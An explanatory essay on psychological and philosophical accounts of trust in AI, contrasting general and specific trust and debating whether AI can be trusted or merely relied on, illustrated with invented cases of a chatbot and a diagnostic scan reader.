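# Trust in AI systems: whether it can be complete, and why people trust one AI while distrusting AI in general

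## What trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists mostly study when and why people trust AI systems, while philosophers ask whether such trust makes sense and what would justify it. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because "trust" can mean a belief about a system, an attitude towards it, or the act of depending on it.

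An invented case shows how trust, reliance and trustworthiness differ. Ruth tells a pollster that she distrusts AI. That evening her calf is swollen and sore, and she describes it to the chatbot she uses most days. It replies that the most likely cause is a strained muscle, and she goes to bed without calling anyone. A swollen calf can also be a sign of a blood clot, so a wrong answer could seriously harm her.

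Ruth has not necessarily contradicted herself. Her answer to the pollster was about AI as a category or technology, and trust in AI in that sense is *general trust*. Her evening involved one identified system, and trust in a particular system is *specific trust*. Cases like hers raise the questions of whether a program is the kind of thing anyone can trust, and why specific and general trust differ.

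### Two definitions

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way, as a climber relies on a rope. Most people who write about trust think it involves more than reliance, but they disagree about what else it involves.

The definition of trust that psychologists use most comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster must expect the other party to do a particular thing that matters to the truster, and must be willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Predictability is therefore not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but sensible employees won't make themselves vulnerable to him by bringing it.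 Taking a risk is not enough either. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather under this definition, because the weather is not a party.

Mayer and colleagues had working relationships between people in mind, and they limited their definition to trust in an identifiable party whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of its own. A chatbot can meet that definition, at least for users who treat it as something with intentions, but AI in general seems not to, because a whole technology is not an identifiable party. Taken strictly, then, the standard definition fits Ruth's evening better than it fits what she told the pollster.

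In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation, and the definition doesn't require it to have a will. Lee and See borrowed a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions feed behaviour. They classed trust as an attitude, and the willingness described by Mayer and colleagues as an intention. They worried that researchers who equate trust with intention would confuse the effects of trust with those of workload, self-confidence and the many other things that shape what people intend to do.

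*Trust Us*, a conference paper on appropriate trust in AI, joins the two definitions in a simple model in which a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk to form the intention. Researchers often blur the two. For example, *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) credits the "willingness to be vulnerable" wording to Lee and See. The confusion is harmless in a definition but matters more in an experiment, where researchers have to decide whether to ask people how they feel about a system or whether they would risk something by relying on it.

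### Trust to do what?

People usually trust someone to do a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses the political theorist Russell Hardin's formula "A trusts B to do X", which philosophers call three-place trust because it relates A, B and X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plants while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about ability. An employee with strong technical skills may be a safe choice to do the analysis but a poor choice to make the first call to an important client.

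The question "Do you trust AI?" properly specifies only A. It gives a category for B and nothing for X. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), proposes asking "Trust which AI to do what?" instead, and people do answer surveys differently when the question names an application. Ruth had to fill in B and X herself, and the pollster cannot know how she did it. She may have thought of military drones, or of software that screens job applicants. By the evening, B was this chatbot and X was telling a strain from something worse. There was arguably a second X, since she was also counting on somebody to keep a description of her body private, and she may never have considered whether she trusted the chatbot with that.

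The pollster's question can also mislead if the only options are "trust" and "distrust". The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, describes the two as opposites with a gap between them, so someone can have neither attitude. A respondent who has never thought about AI as a whole may pick "distrust" as the more cautious way of saying that she doesn't know.

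Some philosophers deny that the three-place form is basic. Paul Faulkner argues that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task, so plain "A trusts B" must be more basic. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love and friendship, pointing out that hardly anyone thinks Antony's love for Cleopatra is built up from his loving her *for* various things. Katherine Hawley instead derives plain trust from the three-place kind, treating it as reliance on someone to meet whatever commitments they have.

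If plain trust can come first, Ruth may simply trust her chatbot without having particular tasks in mind, and its record on swollen calves would have little to do with why. But the dispute doesn't help with the pollster's question, because "AI" does not refer to one particular thing, whereas infants and lovers trust a particular person.

### From belief to behaviour

*Trustworthiness* is the set of qualities that make someone or something deserve trust, whether or not anybody trusts it. Everett and colleagues separate it from *perceived trustworthiness*, the impression that people form of those qualities. Engineers can make a system safer and more accurate, but they cannot program this impression, because people form it themselves from whatever cues they have. A system can therefore seem more or less trustworthy than it is. The evidence that Everett and colleagues cite is mixed, for example,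 on whether people trust a system more when they can inspect its workings.

In the usual model, perceived trustworthiness leads to an attitude of trust, which may then lead to trusting behaviour. Ruth judges that the chatbot knows about muscles, becomes willing to go by what it tells her, and goes to bed. Mayer and colleagues noted that the risk begins only when someone acts. They proposed that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, leaving aside anything to do with the other party, and act only if the trust is greater. The same attitude can therefore lead to different behaviour. If Ruth's father had died of a clot, she might have trusted the chatbot just as much and still gone to hospital.

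Lee and See give more reasons why trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or decide that switching it on isn't worth the effort. People can also rely on what they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that someone with no alternative may cooperate without trust. If Ruth's clinic was shut and the nurses' helpline had a two-hour queue, her reliance that evening may reflect a shortage of nurses rather than trust. It would help to know what she would have done if the helpline had answered.

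Researchers have long known that some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it. Ruth does the reverse, and the evidence for that pattern is newer and more limited. Everett and colleagues cite work in which people call AI untrustworthy but still revise their moral judgements on its advice. In one cross-cultural study, which was a preprint at the time of their review, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but shifted their judgements about as much for either. These shifts don't establish that people trust AI more than they say. Many researchers describe them as persuasion, and an argument can persuade someone who doesn't trust its source. Everett and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat use of AI as a sign that the public trusts it, which seems right.

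Other behavioural measures also have problems. In the trust game, a standard tool of experimental economics, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Some researchers have used an AI as the second player. An AI is unlikely to value money as a person does, so it is hard to know what the amount sent measures.

### Competence and good faith

Suppose now that Ruth does trust her chatbot about the calf. She may expect it to be right, or she may expect it to be honest with her. Drawing on earlier work on robots, Everett and colleagues distinguish *performance trust*, the expectation that a system is competent and reliable, from *moral trust*, the expectation that it is sincere and will act ethically. A system can earn one without the other because it may be very capable but deceptive, or well-meaning in its design but often wrong.

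Older models already had the distinction in some form. Mayer and colleagues traced trustworthiness to ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the truster) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts). Ability applies fairly well to software, but Haritz and colleagues observe that benevolence and integrity fit it badly, since it is not obvious that a program wants anything. Everett and colleagues reply as psychologists that moral trust requires only that people *treat* the system as a moral agent and judge it as one. This is enough to describe what people feel, but not to establish whether they have any reason to feel it. Philosophers who add further conditions to trust address that question.

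This distinction helps with Ruth's two statements, which may involve different kinds of trust as well as different objects. People asked about AI in the abstract may well think of harm and bad motives. Everett and colleagues mention autonomous weapons, which people strongly distrust, largely because they see them as less moral, even though the weapons could prove more efficient than soldiers. A person asking about her leg mostly wants a correct answer. So Ruth could have low moral trust in AI and high performance trust in her chatbot without contradiction. Many questionnaires would miss this difference. One widely used scale lists "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" together, and a single total cannot show which one a respondent doubted.

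Mayer and colleagues discuss a manager with great ability and doubtful integrity who always treats one employee well, sometimes at the expense of the others. The employee has every reason to expect good treatment tomorrow, but some reason to worry that he will eventually mistreat her too. Mayer and colleagues leave open whether she should trust him, and suggest that the answer depends partly on how trusting she is by temperament. A user whose chatbot has always been helpful, but who thinks badly of the industry behind it, is in a similar position.

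Trust may also rest either on evidence about the trusted party or on feeling towards it, which psychologists call *affective trust*. This distinction is separate from the one between trust in accuracy and trust in honesty, since a warm feeling towards a chatbot can raise a user's opinion of either just as easily.

### Disposition, situation and learning

In 2015 Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and sorted the causes of variation in trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's stable tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. *Situational trust* varies with the context, including the task, the stakes and the person's state. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knows of a particular system, either from past experience or from its current performance. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak and colleagues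 (2017) call this framework the most detailed on how the field in which people use a technology might affect their trust in it.

Specific trust belongs mostly to the learned layer, though the situation raises or lowers it. Ruth has months of conversations to go on, and that night she is also worried and tired.

General trust is an attitude towards a technology, while a disposition to trust is a trait of the person, although the two look alike and some researchers treat them as the same thing. A week of bad news about AI could lower Ruth's general trust without changing her character. The tendency to trust automation is only loosely tied to the tendency to trust other people. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 between them in England, and weaker ones in Germany and Singapore. General trust is probably a mixture of disposition and second-hand learning. Lee and See's model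 allows for second-hand learning, as it includes reputation and gossip among the influences on what people believe about a system.

Mayer and colleagues proposed that a person's general readiness to trust matters most before she has any information about the other party. If that holds for machines, Ruth's disposition should affect her trust in her chatbot less each month, while her view of AI as a whole, which she has no direct way to test, should stay closer to where it began. Her trust in the chatbot could then end up higher or lower than her trust in AI in general, because experience of a system can teach someone to trust it more or less.

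### Three meanings of full trust

People who ask whether they can *fully* trust an AI may mean different things. Some mean trust of the full kind, as between friends, in which one person counts on another's goodwill or word and feels betrayed if let down. Someone whose alarm clock fails is only disappointed. Many philosophers hold that only the full kind counts as trust.

Others mean trust that extends to every domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that people often trust even each other in this way. Mayer and colleagues expected judgements of ability not to carry over between dissimilar tasks. This limit is easy to forget with a chatbot, because people can ask about a recipe, a tax return and a swollen calf in the same window and get answers in the same even tone.

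Full trust can also mean trust without checking. The 1995 definition suggests this, since it describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party. The philosophical version is stronger and holds that, past some threshold, the more one monitors, the less one trusts. A woman who trusts her husband to drive straight home and then follows him in a second car does not seem to trust him any more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that parents who lend a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager, but it also concedes that nobody has said exactly how much checking is too much. If Ruth looks up every reply on a hospital's website, she is like the woman following her husband, but deciding to see a doctor if the swelling lasts until Friday is closer to buying insurance.

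These meanings are independent. Someone can use a pocket calculator for twenty years without checking its answers, yet trust it only with arithmetic and not feel betrayed when the battery dies. Most people trust a close friend in the rich sense but would not let her operate on them. An argument that a program has no goodwill, if it succeeds, rules out trust that is full in kind, but it does not settle whether Ruth would be wise to stop checking.

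## The view that only people can be trusted

Many philosophers accept the argument about goodwill. They think a program is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, however well it works, and that people who say they trust one are either just relying on it or mistaken about what it is. Everett and colleagues cite two blunt statements of this view, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's phrase "conceptual nonsense" and an older slogan from research on online trust, "people trust people, not technology". Freiman (2022) points out in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* that the objectors often appeal to decades of work on the concept of trust. Much of that work was about what trust between people adds to reliance and had nothing to do with computers.

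### Disappointment and betrayal

Annette Baier gave the best-known account of how trust differs from mere reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her view, someone who trusts relies on another person's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied instead on his habits, which were so regular that they could set their clocks by his daily walk. He had never agreed to keep time for them. If he had slept in one day, Baier wrote, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

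People can even rely on someone they mean to harm. *Limits of trust in medical AI*, a 2020 article, describes a thief who relies on a woman called Jane to leave her house at nine in the morning. It sounds wrong to say that he trusts her the way a patient trusts a doctor. Yet he seems to meet the standard definition of trust that psychologists use, because he makes himself vulnerable to Jane's actions and expects her to do something that matters to him. If the philosophers are right that he doesn't trust her, that definition leaves something out.

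Relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Richard Holton raised this problem in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) and looked for the answer in the attitude of the person who trusts. She takes a *participant stance*, treating the other as someone it makes sense to thank or resent, and is ready to feel betrayed if the other lets her down. The philosopher Alberto Giubilini retells Holton's example of a rock climber who can either grab a rope or take a companion's hand. Even if she thinks the two equally likely to hold, she has an extra reason to take the hand, because doing so is an act of trust between them. Giubilini adds that she can use physics to work out whether the rope will hold, but cannot calculate whether her companion will make the effort. That seems too strong, since people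 predict one another's willingness all the time, although a companion, unlike a rope, can decide not to try.

In *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), Karen Jones described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence in the matter at hand. In her account, the truster also expects that person to be moved directly by the thought that someone is counting on her. Suppose Ruth had phoned her sister, a nurse, and heard the same opinion about a strained muscle. She would have expected her sister to know about calf injuries, and also to think harder because it was Ruth's leg and Ruth was going to act on the answer.

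### Ryan's argument

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that AI technology itself should be trustworthy, along with the people and organisations around it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, replied that AI cannot be trustworthy because nobody can trust it. He started from five features he found in accounts of trust between people. Someone who trusts another person to do something is confident that the person will do it, believes the person is competent, and is vulnerable if the person fails. The one who trusts may also feel betrayed by a failure, and may have a view about why the person will do it.

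Ryan grants that AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. Half of the Americans in one survey he cites feared AI, but people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. Competence is a matter for engineers, and people are vulnerable to AI whether or not they choose to use it. The remaining conditions are betrayal and motive, which theories of trust treat differently.

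According to what Ryan calls the *rational account*, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what one needs, whatever their motive. Giubilini quotes an especially pure version, in which Mariarosaria Taddeo models trust between artificial agents. One agent divides another's successes by its attempts and trusts it if the result is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent that succeeded 94 times out of 100 would be trusted. A good AI system can pass a test like this, but the test looks very like the engineers' definition of reliability quoted in *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, which is the probability that an item will perform its function under given conditions for a given time.

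Ryan concludes that the rational account is an account of reliance, not trust. In an example he takes from Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him to behave well, so the rational account implies that they can trust him, which Ryan thinks is plainly false. He also cites Onora O'Neill's observation that people sometimes trust those with a poor record, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty. She argued that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but needn't agree about whether to trust that person.

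This is the most disputable step in Ryan's argument. A defender of the rational account could say that the women do trust their employer to treat them fairly at work, but have a low opinion of him. Anyone who thinks trust doesn't require a good motive will not object that the rational account leaves motives out. But a rational account can include motives. Russell Hardin, for example, thought we trust people who have reasons of their own to take our interests into account. *Limits of trust in medical AI* quotes him as saying that he would not "in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. So the view that AI is not a proper object of trust does not depend on Baier's or Jones's theory.

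Baier and Jones defend the *affective account*, which holds that trust requires goodwill from the trusted party. Ryan argues that AI cannot have goodwill because it feels nothing. Engineers may give a system goals and program it to imitate concern, but if it has no feelings, nothing matters to it, including the fact that someone is counting on it.

Under the *normative account*, when we trust someone, we expect them to do what they ought to do and hold them responsible if they don't. Ryan imagines a friend who asks him to keep a secret, then reveals that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. Someone fit to be trusted with secrets must be able to see that he should reveal this one, and must answer for his choice either way. Ryan thinks AI does not meet this standard because it cannot appropriately be blamed. He would instead blame the people who build and use it.

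He therefore recommends that people say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Deroy similarly worries that the word "trustworthy" encourages people to treat AI as more than a tool. Giubilini explains that if trust is the wrong attitude towards a tool, distrust is wrong for the same reason. In that case, Ruth's answer to the pollster was as confused as the opposite answer would have been, and she should have said how reliable she thinks AI systems are.

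### What trust is for

Ryan's argument depends on definitions, so an opponent can always propose different ones. Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, tries to avoid this problem by asking why people have a concept of trust. He builds on work by Jones and Thomas Simpson, who trace the concept to people's dependence on each other and their need to make that dependence less dangerous.

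Al thinks trust reduces the danger because it shows the other person that someone is counting on them, and a trustworthy person treats this as an extra reason to come through. A friend keeps a secret partly because someone trusted her with it. Trust has no such effect on machines. Al points out in a summary of the article, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, that relying on a car not to break down does nothing to prevent a breakdown, and that YouTube's algorithm won't recommend better videos to a viewer who trusts it. Blaming a friend who gave away a secret may change how she behaves, but shouting at Google Maps will not improve the next route.

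With this argument, Al can answer people who say that we trust plenty of things that aren't human. He agrees that we do. A dog can respond to its owner's trust, and so can a hospital, through the people who work there. He thinks a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect. "Only people can be trusted" is therefore a slightly loose name for his position, which is that trust is appropriate only toward things that can respond to it. He can also answer the complaint that human trust is an unfair standard for machines. If the point of trust is to give the other party a reason to act well, then trusting something that cannot take trust as a reason does not serve that purpose, whatever its other distinctive features.

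But trust may have more than one function. Ryan himself quotes the idea that trust reduces complexity by letting people act without first settling every doubt. Someone who stops checking her calendar app gets that benefit in full, even though the app isn't aware of her. Al has shown that people's dealings with machines like these lack one important function of trust, but a critic can accept this and still deny that this function matters most.

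### Whether feeling betrayed proves anything

Suppose Ruth's swollen calf turns out to be a clot and she feels betrayed by the chatbot. Her feeling may show that she trusted it, since for Holton trust depends on the stance of the person who trusts, and Ruth was evidently ready to feel betrayed. But it doesn't show that the chatbot betrayed her, just as a fear of house spiders doesn't show that they are dangerous.

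Ryan more or less accepts this, since he describes people's trust in AI as misplaced. That description is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI lacks "the capacity to be trusted", because misplaced trust is still trust. He would do better to say that people can trust an AI but are always mistaken to do so. Al faces the same issue when critics accuse him of denying attitudes that people really have, and he too can accept that people have these attitudes.

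One of Ryan's examples comes from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines riding in a self-driving car with a humanlike robot, Johnny Bot, as chauffeur. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses to drive through a red light and resists when Tavani tries to take over. Tavani says he felt let down by "him", but concedes that calling this a betrayal would be unfair, because the robot's software left it no freedom to do anything else.

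Feeling betrayed by a machine may not show what the user believes about it. According to the Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, someone could be right to feel betrayed by her alarm clock without supposing that it ever wished her well. There is also some reason to expect such feelings to mislead. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, argues that certain displays of emotion are good evidence of trustworthiness in people, so we have learnt to judge others by them. An AI system designed for social interaction can produce the same displays, and users may still take them as evidence of trustworthiness when they no longer are.

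Ryan supports his case by noting that people don't typically feel betrayed by a broken lift or a dog that tears up the couch. But the absence of that feeling doesn't prove that AI can't betray us, just as its presence doesn't prove that AI can. His real reason is that only full moral agents can betray anyone, and he needs a separate argument to show that no AI is one. The contrast between betrayal and disappointment helps explain what the view claims, but it is not independent evidence for it.

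### Chatbots that promise and explain

Ryan and Al both limit their arguments to *narrow AI*, meaning systems designed for specific tasks, and in 2020 Ryan called anything more general speculative. Their examples include fraud detectors, driverless cars and video recommendations. A chatbot that will discuss both a tax return and a swollen leg is not narrow in that sense. It also gives reasons, refuses requests on moral grounds and says that it will keep a secret, all of which bear directly on their conditions for trust.

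To start with Al's condition, if Ruth had typed that the clinic was shut and that she was counting on the chatbot, it might well have given a more cautious answer. So it's no longer obvious that telling a machine you are counting on it has no effect. Al could reply that the chatbot responds to Ruth's words and not to her trust, since counting on it silently would have changed nothing. But her sister couldn't have responded to silent trust either, and might also have been taken in if Ruth had only pretended to be counting on her.

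The difference must then be in why the response changes. Her sister takes Ruth's dependence as a reason to be careful, whereas the chatbot may only have learnt that cautious text tends to follow sentences like Ruth's. Al needs a distinction like this anyway, because he says that a dog can respond to trust but a parrot talking on command does not. A chatbot seems to understand far more of what Ruth typed than a dog would, but it may care much less about her. Al doesn't say enough about what responsiveness involves for us to know which of these matters.

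Whether an AI can meet Jones's condition depends on whether it can care. Ryan describes a machine's emotional reactions as pre-defined responses. That describes current chatbots poorly, since developers train them on huge amounts of text and do not write their replies. But training doesn't show that a chatbot cares, because a model that has learnt to sound concerned will do so whether or not it feels anything. Ryan assumes that caring requires feeling and that AI has no feelings. Both assumptions are plausible for today's systems, but no agreed test could confirm the second. Giubilini doubts that people will ever agree on what consciousness or autonomy is. If he is right, an argument that rests on them will stay unresolved for as long as machines keep becoming more like us.

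The normative condition requires that the trusted party can be responsible for what it does. Ryan wanted a trusted friend to be able to reveal a secret for a good moral reason, and chatbots do refuse requests and give moral reasons for refusing. He might answer, as Tavani did about Johnny Bot, that the software could not have done otherwise. That answer is risky because the same may be true of people. Holton took the participant stance from P. F. Strawson, who argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that we can resent one another without first settling whether human actions are determined. If Strawson was right, lacking the freedom to do otherwise doesn't by itself excuse a chatbot from blame.

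A better answer starts from what happens after a broken promise. If Ruth's sister promises to keep a secret and then tells their mother, Ruth can demand an explanation, and her sister has to live with having let her down. A chatbot that has typed "I'll keep this between us" can also produce an explanation and an apology. But it may have had no control over who could read the conversation, and the next day it may have no record of the promise. It also has no reputation or friendship of its own to lose. A more eloquent model would have the same problems. On this point, I expect the view to hold for current chatbots, though a system with a lasting memory and something of its own at stake would be a harder case.

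### Whether ordinary usage counts

In 2021, Georg Starke and co-authors argued against *Limits of trust in medical AI* that people say they trust all sorts of things, including bridges, cars and local governments. They added that people trust artificial agents every day with jobs that humans used to do. *Data over dialogue* (2025), by the same author as the earlier paper, responds to them.

In the preprint *Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion*, Landes, Claessens and Everett (2026) also tested experimentally how people use the word "trust". Everett and colleagues report that participants found "I trust the AI" sensible and natural to say, but not "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". Their report gives no sample size and does not describe the design beyond this comparison, so the result shows the direction of people's judgements but not how strongly or widely they held them.

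If the result is sound, it is evidence against the claim that trust in AI is conceptual nonsense, at least if "nonsense" means something competent speakers would reject, as they reject trust in a number. It is weaker evidence about whether people have the richer kind of trust in mind, because hardly anyone depends on the number five to do anything. A comparison with "I trust the rope" would be more informative, since people who accept that sentence as well might mean only that they rely on both the AI and the rope. Everett and colleagues do take the preprint to suggest that people think AI can have good intentions, which would distinguish it from a rope. That would fit older findings that people apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them.

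The usual reply is that all this shows how people treat AI, not what AI is, and Everett and colleagues make the same distinction. *Data over dialogue* argues that everyday usage does not completely determine what a concept means, so speaking of trust in AI does not make AI an appropriate object of trust. To explain this usage, Giubilini suggests that people talk of trusting their dog or their car to the extent that they think of it as human, which is why hardly anyone would say that they trust the bus.

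Philosophers who give this reply also rely on usage. Hardin appealed to "our usual sense" of trust, and Baier's example works only because readers agree that it would be odd to say Kant's neighbours were betrayed. If ordinary speakers are good judges of whether that sounds odd, it is hard to see why we should ignore their judgement of sentences about trusting AI.

The best answer is that we can learn what a word means from how people use it without learning everything it applies to. When people call someone trustworthy, they may well mean that he has goodwill or will answer for what he does. They are the authorities on what they mean, but they have no special authority on whether a chatbot has goodwill, just as a fluent speaker may know exactly what "poisonous" means and still be wrong about whether a mushroom is poisonous. This answer works only if goodwill or responsibility is part of the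 ordinary meaning of "trustworthy", and some philosophers deny that it is. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, thinks a climber can trust her rope, which has neither.

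## The view that AI can be trusted without being a person

Since 2020 several other philosophers have argued, like Nguyen, that trust doesn't require goodwill or responsibility, most of them with AI in mind. They agree that trust is more than reliance. Some think the difference lies in the state of mind of the person who trusts, and others in what the system is supposed to do, but none of them think it lies in the motives of the thing trusted.

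Suppose a man called Omar has a chest scan after two months of coughing. An AI system reads the scan and reports a small nodule that doesn't look like cancer. The radiologist on duty passes the report on without looking at the scan. Omar could ask for a second opinion, but he accepts the reading and turns down a biopsy. Ryan would say that Omar merely relied on the AI. Ryan's opponents think Omar may have trusted it, though they disagree about what trust would require.

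### Trust as not asking questions

Nguyen defines trusting something to do a job as having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will. Someone with this attitude tends to accept straight away that the thing will do the job, and to brush off doubts about accepting it. Nguyen took this two-part structure from Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to let that intention be deflected. The purpose in both cases is to save effort, since nobody has time to keep reopening every question.

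Omar trusts the AI if he reads the report and goes back to thinking about his tax return, but he relies on it without trusting it if he turns down the biopsy and then lies awake wondering whether software can tell a harmless nodule from a tumour. Nguyen noticed the same difference in himself after another driver hit his car head-on. He still relied on other drivers as much as before, and his opinion of their goodwill hadn't changed, but he could no longer put them out of his mind. It seems natural to say he had stopped trusting them, which is a problem for the idea that trust is a favourable view of other people's goodwill.

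People who trust something unquestioningly may have investigated it first, and strong enough evidence can make them start questioning it again. They can also trust something while having general doubts about it. Nguyen imagines a researcher called Esi who studies how fallible memory is and accepts that her own is fallible too. She still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question her recollection of what she had for breakfast. If he is right, Ruth could have serious doubts about AI, even about her own chatbot, and still trust the chatbot because she never applies those doubts to the answer she is reading.

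Nguyen accepts that readiness to feel betrayed is a sign of trust, but he thinks things other than people can also make us feel betrayed. A failing memory or a shaky hand can do so, even though neither has any goodwill toward us. He thinks this happens when something we had treated as part of ourselves stops working that way. He calls the outlook behind such feelings the *integrative stance*, and he extends it to tools that people make part of how they act. He would feel something like betrayal if his car's steering failed, but only annoyance if a bookshelf collapsed.

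By this standard, Omar may have no reason to feel betrayed, even if the nodule turns out to be a tumour. He encountered the AI only once, through a report, and it was never part of how he thinks. Nguyen finds it odd to speak of betrayal by a distant official who mishandles a visa application, however angry the applicant may be. A radiologist who has used the system every day for two years could more plausibly feel betrayed, as could someone who consults a chatbot on most of her decisions. Nguyen's account of betrayal therefore suits trust that grows through daily use, although his definition of trust also covers a patient who acts on one report.

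The definition also seems to get some cases wrong. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, cites Gordon's examples of people who seem to trust someone while still monitoring what that person does. He also points out that, under the definition, Kant's neighbours would count as trusting Kant once they stopped thinking about whether he would appear, though Baier used their case as an example of what trust is not. Nguyen can reply that he and Baier describe different forms of trust. But this reply weakens his challenge to Ryan, who could accept everything Nguyen says about ropes and memories and still deny that anyone can trust an AI in Baier's sense.

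Viehoff doubts that the two sides can be reconciled so easily, because their accounts draw the line between mere reliance and trust in different places. He allows that trust between people and trust in tools might have different central cases, in which case each side could be right about its own.

### Trust in layers

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) also connect trust with not checking in *Trust does not need to be human*, their reply to *Limits of trust in medical AI*. They describe several layers of trust. In *simple trust*, a person is willing to rely on a system for some purpose and plans to do so without deliberately seeking or processing more information about whether it is suited to that purpose. *Reflective trust* adds the belief that this reliance is justified. A person has *paradigmatic trust* when they have both simple and reflective trust, and have assessed the system, found that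 experience confirms the assessment, and stopped checking for that reason.

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a doctor might come to trust an AI system. At first she merely relies on it, revising her opinion of it as she uses it and talks to experts and other users. She trusts it once she stops revising her opinion and simply relies on it.

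Omar has simple trust if he acted on the reading and made no effort to find out how good the AI is. He also has reflective trust if he thought he didn't need to find out, perhaps because a nurse had told him about a successful trial. He probably can't have paradigmatic trust, since he has no experience of the system, but the radiologist may have it. A missed tumour might show that Omar's belief was false, or that the radiologist stopped checking too soon. The definitions don't imply that the AI has let anyone down in any further way.

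Simple trust is very easy to achieve. A radiologist who plans not to check the system because she has forty scans to get through seems to qualify just as well as one who has studied its record. Viehoff notes that the condition is weak enough to cover much simpler artefacts too. The higher layers of trust partly answer these objections. Ferrario and colleagues can say that the hurried radiologist has simple trust without the belief that would justify it, which fairly describes what is wrong with her conduct. The point about simple artefacts is a problem for them only if they wanted trust to be something special.

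### What the system is supposed to do

Philip Nickel's account of trust in medical AI (2022) keeps more of the traditional view. As Viehoff explains it, trusting something means being disposed to give it discretion over something one values, because one expects both that it will do its job and that it ought to. The second expectation replaces goodwill, since a system can be supposed to do something even if it has no feelings about it. But a system can't be held accountable for a failure, so Nickel directs the blame at its designers.

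On this account, whether the AI was trusted depends heavily on whether anyone looked at Omar's scan again. If the radiologist rereads every scan and treats the AI's report as a prompt, she gives the system little or no discretion, so she doesn't trust it in Nickel's sense. In Omar's case the AI's reading was final. But it is debatable whether Omar gave it that authority, because the hospital chose the system, the radiologist chose not to look, and he decided only whether to act on the result.

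Nickel's account also distinguishes a breach of trust from bad luck. If the AI missed a tumour that was clearly visible on the scan, it failed to do what it ought to have done. If the tumour was too small for any scanner to pick up, Omar was unlucky and has no complaint against the AI or its designers.

However, if the designers get all the blame, they may be the ones Omar trusts. Durán and Pozzi (2025) call this the *reductive* account in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate. One reply is that people can judge a particular system differently from its makers. Nguyen gives the example of a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope. The manufacturer's good intentions don't help her much, because she needs to know what has happened to this rope since it left the factory. Similarly, a hospital might have full confidence in the company that built its AI,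 but less in the AI's performance since the hospital replaced its scanners.

Even a good account of trust leaves open who or what deserves it. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without medical qualifications before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) therefore start with trustworthiness. They complain that governments and companies publish lists of features that trustworthy AI should have, such as safety and transparency, without explaining why those features belong on the list.

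Simion and Kelp think an AI is trustworthy to the extent that it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations, which come from its function. Hearts and washing machines can malfunction, so there are standards for how they should work, even though neither has a will. Choi's *The Trustworthiness of AI* credits the account with giving the items on those lists a common rationale. The account also explains why the list should vary from one system to another. Simion and Kelp think a system for scoring creditworthiness should explain its decisions, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. They think a diagnostic system has less need to explain itself to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. Omar might disagree if the AI had been unsure about his nodule and nobody had told him.

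How trustworthy a person or an AI must be depends on the context, including which tasks matter to the people asking. In Simion and Kelp's example, a physician's patients and her hospital may have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy. Similarly, the AI might be trustworthy enough for a manager who wants to sort thousands of routine scans by urgency, but not for Omar, who wants to know whether to have a biopsy.

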